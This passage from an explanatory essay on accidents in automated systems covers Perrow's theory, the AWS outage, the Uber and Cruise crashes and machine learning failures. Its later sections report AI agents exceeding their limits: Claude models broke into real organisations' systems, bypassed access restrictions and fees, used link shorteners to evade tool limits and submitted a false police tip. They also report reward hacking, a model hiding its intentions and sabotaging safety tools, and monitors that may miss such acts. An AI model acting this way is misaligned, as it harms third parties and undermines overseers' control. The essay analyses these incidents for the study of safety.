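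Then a bump slows the tank to 9. With the true numbers, the controller would set the throttle to 9.5 notches and the tank would be back at 10 a second later. With the false ones, it sets the throttle to 17 notches, and the speed jumps to 11.5. It then brakes with the equivalent of minus 13 notches of throttle, and the speed drops to 7.75. The next correction raises it to 13.4. Each swing is one and a half times as large as the one before.

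The swings also correct the estimates. They give the controller measurements that differ from one another, and two of these are enough to rule out every pair except 0.9 and 0.2. The tank then settles, and the drift can start again.

Both parts worked correctly, since the estimator found numbers that fitted the data and the controller set the right throttle for those numbers. A tester who watched the tank cruise for a hundred hours would have seen only good control. Engineers can now reduce bursting by pausing the estimation when the data carry no information, or by deliberately varying the throttle slightly. Williams and Yampolskiy take bursting as a sign that added complexity tends to add risk. But it is only one example, and a simpler controller with a fixed rule could also cause an accident when the tank's load changed.

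### Perrow's argument that some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where several failures, each trivial and each with a backup, combined to damage the reactor. Two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of what was happening inside it.

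Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Its interactions were *complex*, meaning that parts could affect each other outside the normal sequence of production, in ways that operators did not expect and at first could not understand. Its parts were also *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble spreads from one to the next faster than anyone can interrupt it. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items".

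The imaginary tank could have both properties. Suppose its radio and its laser scanner draw on the same battery, so that a long transmission weakens the scanner. The interaction is complex because no diagram of how the tank drives would connect the radio to the scanner. If the planner acts on the weakened scan within a tenth of a second, the coupling is also tight. As with test conditions, there are soon too many combinations of parts to check, since thirty parts form 4,060 groups of three.

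Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives Perrow's example of a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can fill in for a professor who is unable to teach. A railway is tightly coupled but mostly simple. A stalled train holds up the trains behind it, but everyone can see why. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its operators don't have the time they need to work out what is happening.

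The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Perrow doubted that one organisation could both leave people on the spot free to improvise, as a complex system needs, and have everybody follow central orders at once, as a tightly coupled one needs. Backups add parts, and therefore interactions. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) cites an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem found in its flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

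Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. The practical importance of this claim depends on how often they happen, which the theory does not specify. If a type of plant has one chance in 10,000 of a serious interaction accident each year, 400 such plants running for 25 years have a 63 percent chance of at least one. At one chance in 100 million, the chance falls to 0.01 percent. At either rate, an accident would be inevitable if the plants ran forever, but plants have limited lives. Williams and Yampolskiy report the same objection from Shrivastava and colleagues, who called inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait for an accident is longer than the life of the system.

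### Leveson's account: safety as control

In a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had been told to make it hold every setting and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did both. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, but the computer had not yet increased the flow of cooling water to match. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

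Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses this case to show that safety is a property of the whole system. The sensor and the computer both did what their specifications required. A part is reliable if it does its job every time, but it can still be dangerous if that job is wrong for the circumstances. Replacing the computer with a better one, or adding a second, would not have prevented the accident.

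Leveson holds that accidents come from inadequate control over the interactions between parts. A safe design for the reactor would have to enforce a limit such as "no catalyst without enough cooling", and nothing in the plant enforced it. Such control can come from software, a valve, an operator, a manager's rule or a regulator. She puts the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the legs and the software each met their requirements, in the same class. Most likely, the jolt of the legs unfolding produced a signal that the software treated as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still above the ground.

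Leveson also objects to explaining an accident as a chain of events, because the investigator chooses where the chain starts and how to link the events. In 1995, the pilots of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, asked to fly toward a radio beacon named Rozo. Their chart identified it as R, but entering R in the flight computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilots entered the wrong letter after making that request, from a hurried captain to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explanation fits the events, so an investigator looking for someone to blame can stop at the captain.

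Leveson's account also has a weakness, because one can cite any accident as proof that control was inadequate. The theory becomes testable when someone uses it to predict which interactions will do harm, and she has used it to build a method for finding hazards.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also criticize Perrow's evidence in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointing out that his chart of industries does not match those industries' accident records. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. He rated manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have based his ratings partly on a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents, which would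 make the argument circular.

The deeper disagreement is whether complexity and coupling come with the technology. Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers choose them. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Designers do not build this much slack into every system because it costs money and reduces performance. For example, more aircraft could land each hour if they flew closer together.

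### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley took the opposite approach to Perrow. They looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents and asked what those organisations had in common. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. *Organizing for Reliability* describes such organisations as complex, risky and short of time, and the best of them as "nearly error free".

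Karl Weick and colleagues later summarised the findings as five habits. People in these organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let those with the most experience decide. Front-line workers may break a foolish rule in an emergency. The school answered Perrow's dilemma about central and local control by arguing that shared training and goals provide the central direction, so the organisation can leave decisions to the people on the spot.

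The choice of cases weakens this answer. If Leveson and colleagues are right about air traffic control, its good record owes a lot to loose coupling and does not show that an organisation can master a tightly coupled system. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when a crew can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) therefore argues that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Selection is also a problem, because researchers who visit only organisations with few accidents cannot tell whether the others have the same habits.

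*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) challenges Perrow differently, arguing that many famous disasters were foreseeable. In its account, people inside the organisations knew of the hazards, but schedules, incentives and a dislike of bad news kept them from acting. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for instance, engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in the cold. The paper's account fits Challenger better than Perrow's picture of baffled operators does. But large organisations also receive many warnings about things that never happen, and studying only disasters leaves those warnings out.

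### What evidence would tell the views apart

A crash seems to support Perrow's view, while the long decline in crashes seems to support that of the Berkeley researchers. Leveson and colleagues note that even a collection of near misses with nuclear weapons can be read either way, as evidence of luck or of defences that worked.

A fairer test would begin with designs instead of industries. Researchers would rate particular systems for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, then compare systems capable of similar harm. If Perrow is right, the complex and tightly coupled designs will have more interaction accidents even when the best organisations run them. High-reliability researchers would expect that, among plants of the same design, those that keep up the five habits will have fewer accidents over decades. Leveson's theory predicts that accidents will fall when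 engineers change a design to control a dangerous interaction, whoever runs the plant.

Such tests take a long time when accidents are rare. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 2 percent every year, which most people would find appalling. The chance of getting through 60 years without one would still be 0.98^60, or about 30 percent. The clean record that Leveson and colleagues cite is therefore weak evidence against Perrow. The airline record is far stronger evidence because airlines make millions of flights a year. It shows that a technology Perrow placed in his most dangerous category can become very safe.

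The theories may also apply to different periods in the life of the same organisation. Shrivastava and colleagues, as summarised by Williams and Yampolskiy, argue that crews gradually depart from written procedure because shortcuts save time and nothing bad happens. The parts of the organisation then work more and more independently. When an emergency requires them to act together, they are out of practice, and the system behaves as Perrow described. This account is plausible, but it makes both theories harder to refute, since a supporter of high reliability theory can always say that an organisation had stopped being reliable before its accident. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticises both schools for neglecting how the software was developed.

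### Amazon's automated processes undo each other's work

On the night of 19 October 2025, much of Amazon's cloud computing service in Northern Virginia stopped working. The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many of Amazon's other services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company's own account, describes two kinds of program that keep these entries up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, running independently in case one fails, put the plans into effect. That night the following happened:

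1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the database's main entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
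4. The faster Enactor finished and ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. It deleted the old plan that had just come into force.
5. The entry was now empty, and the deletion left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan.

Engineers had to repair the entry by hand. AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, a hidden defect that appears only when events happen in a certain order. This makes the outage a software fault if the whole address system counts as one part. But checking for a newer plan, applying it and deleting old ones are all sensible steps, and each ran as its programmers had written it, so the outage can also be classed as a bad interaction between steps.

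Perrow's warning about backups fits this case well, since a single Enactor could not have raced against itself. Leveson's view fits too, because nothing enforced the rule that a plan in use must not be deleted, and a designer could have enforced it without removing the backups.

The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and more than four fifths of it came after the engineers had restored the address. Amazon rents out virtual computers, and the program that manages the physical servers behind them has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. The leases had lapsed while the database was out of reach. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually restarted selected copies of the program.

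Next, a backlog of network settings built up, and new virtual computers started without working connections. An automatic health check tested them, got no proper response and took healthy equipment out of service. When a later check succeeded, it put the equipment back, and this switching in and out overloaded the health check system. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic removal so that the healthy equipment could carry traffic again.

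This is an example of tight coupling, and most of Amazon's repairs loosen it. Besides fixing the race condition, the company said it would limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove and slow incoming work when a queue grows long. It also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had made the address system safer.

### Drone boats off California

Much less is publicly known about two accidents with the US Navy's uncrewed boats in the summer of 2025 than about Amazon's outage. Jeans reported for Reuters that August that one boat stalled unexpectedly during a July test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's right side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat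 Collision off California* (2025) reports that the stalled boat appears to be Saronic's Corsair and the other BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel out of a harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. The Maritime Executive later wrote that a person had sent it, but the Navy's statement does not confirm this.

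Jeans's explanation of both accidents comes from one anonymous source with direct knowledge of them. The source blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, some parts failed, so these were not purely interaction accidents. But one would expect problems that neither supplier finds alone to occur where their systems connect. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

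In the July collision, as in the one in Victorville, a robot vehicle stopped where nobody expected it to and another failed to avoid it. The published accounts omit details needed to judge how similar the two collisions were, such as whether the moving boat's sensors detected the stalled one and, if so, how its software classified it.

The Navy has since put both types of boat to wider use. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reported that three Corsairs had attacked a maintenance facility for submarines and ships in Iran. The GARC had its first live-fire exercise later that July, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). The GARCs in that exercise ran autonomy software from another company, Anduril, according to Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship*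 (2026). A boat and a program still need testing together, even if each has worked well in other combinations.

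## Learned components: behaviour that nobody wrote down

After the race in Victorville, TerraMax's engineers could trace the truck's stall to duplicate waypoints in a list because people had written every rule that the planner followed. Many newer machines have *learned components*, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Driverless cars use them to label what their sensors detect, and a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of one very large neural network.

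### How training produces behaviour

Suppose the imaginary tank has to tell a wall from a road, and it takes two measurements from each camera image. One, between 0 and 1, is the amount of straight vertical edge in the image. The other, between 0 and 2, is the brightness. A component combines them:

score = a × edges + b × brightness

If the score is above 0.5, the component reports a wall. A training program, not a programmer, chooses a and b. It starts both at zero and adjusts them using photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, it calculates the error by subtracting the score from the right answer, which is 1 for a wall and 0 for a road. It then adds one tenth of the error times the edges to a, and one tenth of the error times the brightness to b.

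Say there are only two photographs. A sunlit white wall measures 1 for edges and 2 for brightness. A road in deep shade measures 0 for both, so its score is right from the start and it never changes the numbers. All the learning comes from the wall:

| Times the program has used the wall photograph | a | b | Score for the wall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
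| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The component now labels both photographs correctly. It also gives brightness twice the weight of edges. No engineer chose that weighting, which came from the photographs. A line-by-line search of the code would find nothing to correct, because the formula and the adjustment rule work as intended.

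An engineer can look at two numbers and spot the problem. A neural network calculates many such sums, applies a simple operation to each result, and feeds the results into further sums, layer after layer. Large networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, and one number can affect many unrelated answers. This makes the networks hard to understand, although researchers can work out what some parts contribute.

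Repairing a learned component also differs from repairing hand-written code. A programmer who finds the code that drops the tank's halt order can rewrite those lines and check what else uses them. An engineer whose network mislabels white walls usually adds photographs of white walls and trains it again. Retraining changes numbers throughout the network, so it may also change how the network labels hedges and parked lorries.

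Engineers accept these drawbacks because they do not know how to write the rules themselves. A pedestrian may be wearing a long raincoat, bending over a pram or standing half hidden behind a van. A network trained on enough examples handles this variety far better than any rules programmers have written.

### Conditions that testers seldom meet

Training fits a component to the conditions in its data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Such a shift can make an accurate test result badly misleading.

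Suppose the tank's vision fails in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes, but in half of all scenes with fresh snow. The army tests it in a mild region, where 1 scene in 100,000 has fresh snow, and then sends it north, where 1 in 100 does. Out of a million scenes in each place, these are the expected numbers:

| | Testing | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 999,990 | 990,000 |
| Failures in ordinary scenes | 100 | 99 |
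| Snow scenes | 10 | 10,000 |
| Failures in snow scenes | 5 | 5,000 |
| All failures | 105 | 5,099 |

The failure rate in use is about 49 times the rate in testing, although the tank is the same and the testers counted correctly.

The test results would also lead engineers to fix the wrong failures. If they halved the failures in ordinary scenes, the tested rate would fall by almost half, but the rate in the north would fall by only 1 percent. Halving the failures in snow would cut the northern rate by almost half, but the total in testing would drop only from 105 to about 102. If the army tested 100,000 scenes, there would be a 37 percent chance that none had snow.

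A tester who thinks of trying snow will easily find the problem, since 1,000 snow scenes would produce about 500 failures. The difficulty is thinking of which conditions to test. Snow is an obvious candidate, but few testers would have thought of a singer's face on the side of a bus, which stops the taxis in Arnold and Toner's scenario.

Distribution shift also affects hand-written software, as it did when the Patriot battery at Dhahran ran for longer than its designers had planned. But the battery's clock error followed a formula, so GAO's auditors could calculate it for any running time. Engineers have no comparable formula for how a network trained on dry roads will label a snowy road.

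### The network that learned the weather

A component can also learn the wrong cue, and an ordinary test may not reveal this. The usual illustration is a story about tanks, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky retold in 2008, noting that he had never found its source. In the story, the US Army wants a neural network that can detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each set. It then classifies all the remaining photographs correctly, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

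Keeping back half the photographs for testing was good practice, but it could not expose the mistake, because the test photographs had the same link between tanks and clouds as the training photographs. A system that detected only the weather would still pass the test.

The small wall detector has the same defect, because the only wall in its training photographs was bright and the only road was dark. It gives a wall in deep shade, with 1 for edges and 0 for brightness, a score of 0.2 and reports a road. It gives a sunlit road, with 0 for edges and 2 for brightness, a score of 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and reports a wall. Adding one training photograph of a wall in shade would correct this. Training would then reduce the weight on brightness to zero, because only a = 1 and b = 0 give both walls a score of 1.

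The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected many versions, dating back to 1992, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They disagree about almost everything. In some, the network learned the weather; in others, the time of day from the shadows, the way a laboratory had developed the film, or the trees around the tanks. Some versions have it separating American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Branwen and others looked for an original report for more than five years and found only writers repeating one another.

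Branwen traces the story to a question about early tank-recognition research, which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin was only speculating that the network might have learned to recognise something other than tanks, and Branwen found that the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided this problem. The work then became classified, and nobody publicly followed up the question. The contradictions and the likely origin make a strong case that the story is a legend, although a missing source alone would prove little, since armies keep secrets.

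A newer story, about a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from a real experiment that people misremember. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the network badly on purpose in 2016 to test whether people could detect the flaw with a tool that shows which parts of an image a network relied on. Almost all of their subjects detected it.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a better example in a 2011 interview. A friend in Italy had trained an early learning machine to tell chorales by Bach from those by music students. Looking through the pages, Minsky noticed that the notes in one bottom corner differed between the two sets, so the machine could separate them without using the rest of the music. This is one man's recollection decades later, but he found the difference himself.

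Branwen accepts that networks can learn wrong cues, but thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. He would rather people used real examples and worried more about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

The wall detector learned from labelled examples. Engineers can also train a component by trial and error, which they call reinforcement learning. The component tries many behaviours, usually in a simulation, and a formula scores each attempt. Training makes the high-scoring behaviours more likely.

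Suppose engineers train the tank's planner with a points system. It gets 1,000 points for reaching the depot, loses one point per second, and loses 500 points whenever the sensor in the front bumper registers an impact.

| Behaviour | Seconds | Impacts at the front bumper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the road | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Drive forward through the hedge and the house | 100 | 2 | −100 |
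| Reverse through the hedge and the house | 200 | 0 | 800 |

The tank learns to reverse through the house. In the original planner, a person had set the obstacle penalty too low, and a careful reader of the specification might have caught the mistake. Here the penalty is high enough, but the engineers never imagined that the tank would drive backwards. They could add a rear sensor, but that would not prevent other behaviour they had failed to imagine.

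A stronger training program can produce a worse result because it tries more behaviours and is more likely to find one that exploits the flaw in the engineers' formula. A weak program that never tried reversing would settle on using the road, and the engineers would think their formula was sound.

Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a particular problem for models that learn to program, because fooling an automatic test can be easier than writing working code. Anthropic published a study of the side effects in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this. If cheating on a score can change how a model behaves in other situations, correcting the score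 afterwards may not undo all the damage.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

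| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
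| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Software has to compare an object's positions at different times to detect that it is crossing a road. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily toward the car's lane as a new object with no history. It then predicted her path from the label alone. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Uber's engineers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

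The braking rules made matters worse. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for applying the brakes very abruptly. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the danger and looked for another path. It did not warn the driver during this delay. If braking within the allowed limits could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car braked as hard as it was allowed to. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

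The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of the pause's effect. When it began, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and moving at 43 miles an hour. Local police estimated that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked hard immediately, but at a much lower speed. Instead, the pause used up about 19 of the 22 metres, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

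Uber had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. MIT's team had faced much the same choice in Victorville when it set the speed below which its car ignored movement. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene during the pause, and the NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

Uber's modified Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

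Test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. The unstable labels are the kind of error that learned components make. But people had chosen to discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to make no allowance for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and to hold back the brakes. With different rules, the same poor labelling might have done no harm. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It also began leaving Volvo's braking system switched on.

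### Cruise and Waymo

A driverless car can also wrongly classify a collision it has just had. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

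Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to move out of traffic. That is sensible after a light knock from another car, but this car had a person underneath it and should have stayed where it was. As in Tempe, a wrong label triggered a rule written for a different situation. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

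Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has issued several recalls since then. A recall of a fleet like this usually means a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a garage. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was injured, and Waymo had already installed the corrected software by the end of 2024.

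In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then went on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations afterwards, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles because they could slow down for a flooded stretch of a fast road and then drive into the water.

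A chain across a driveway, a stopped school bus and a flooded road are all rare in ordinary driving, so errors involving them are consistent with distribution shift. But Waymo has said little in public about which parts of its software produced each error, so these cases do not show that learned components were to blame. The school bus case also shows how hard it is to confirm a repair. A company can install new software across its fleet within days, but it may need months of driving among real buses to find out whether the behaviour has stopped.

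### AI agents on live websites

An AI *agent* is a program built around a language model that works through a task by choosing one action after another, such as opening a web page or running a command. It can act on other people's computers, and it learns its behaviour in the same way as the learned components in a car.

Anthropic disclosed the more serious of its recent cases in the summer of 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on another machine. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

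In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model wrote early in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. A model trained mostly on older text would rarely have seen that date, so the conclusion may be a small example of distribution shift.

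Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions were false. That fairly describes how each run began, but it is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which continued its attack in four runs even after identifying the target in its reasoning as a real system.

Anthropic published a second set of cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and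 were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. While helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

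Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This resembles the tank that reverses through the house. If training rewards finished tasks more than honest reports of failure, a model will tend to learn workarounds. That is a plausible cause of the behaviour, but calling it persistence does not establish the cause.

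The false police tip needs a different explanation, because no restriction prevented it. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It filled in the form for one case with a message that began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

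The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Random selection made it likely that the agent would eventually reach a page where an invented message could do harm. A person with the same instructions would probably have recognised that they should not send a made-up example to a murder investigation. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude seems to have been producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic added that this view might change with further analysis.

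Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when the company contacted them, on 7 October by most accounts and on 8 October by Anthropic's. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

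People notice a tank in somebody's kitchen at once, but they may never notice a false message among real ones. Anthropic keeps transcripts of what its models do, but finding the few that matter is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic had widened the search after its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a break-in from January. The wider search found no other case as severe as the break-ins. But it targeted that kind of case, so it may have missed cases like the one involving the police form, which was open to anyone.

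By then Anthropic had also built a classifier that monitors its tests as they run. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier could easily miss the false tip, because the agent was supposed to be online and used the website in the ordinary way.

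After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. It took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing its training, but acknowledged that this alone is not yet enough. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that examines AI systems, welcomed the disclosure and argued that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

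Anthropic's new tools blocked all the described cases when the company tested them. This is the same kind of evidence as the tank network's perfect score on the photographs its makers had kept back. The test shows that the tools can stop actions Anthropic already knows about, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop an agent that does something new on an unfamiliar page.

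## Supervisors who cannot catch the error in time

Uber put a person behind the wheel in Tempe to brake when its software did not. The officer who gives the imaginary tank its destination has much the same job from a distance. Any officer can tell a house from a road, but to catch the tank's error, the officer must also be watching at the right moment, with an accurate picture and enough time to act.

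Attention fades when nothing happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". One of them was the psychologist John Hawley, who had worked on automated air defence since the 1970s. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and check less after a long run of correct operation. They are also slower to notice trouble than people who run the machine by hand. If the tank makes one dangerous turn in every 1,000 hours of driving, an officer who watches it for eight hours a day will wait an average of 125 shifts for the first one.

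The display may not help a supervisor catch the error, because the software that made the error also produces much of what the display shows. If the tank's program has labelled a white wall as road, the map on the officer's screen shows road. A live camera picture would show the wall, but the officer would have to be looking at it instead of the map.

### How far the tank travels before it stops

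Even an alert officer with a clear picture needs time. The distance a vehicle covers between the first sign of danger and a standstill is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes start to work, and a is how sharply they slow it. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the tank covers 22.2 metres while the officer takes two seconds to react. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 12.3 metres, for a total of about 35. Radio adds a delay, because the picture has to reach the officer and the command has to travel back. The table assumes that this takes half a second altogether.

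| Speed (km/h) | Metres during reaction | Metres during radio delay | Metres while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
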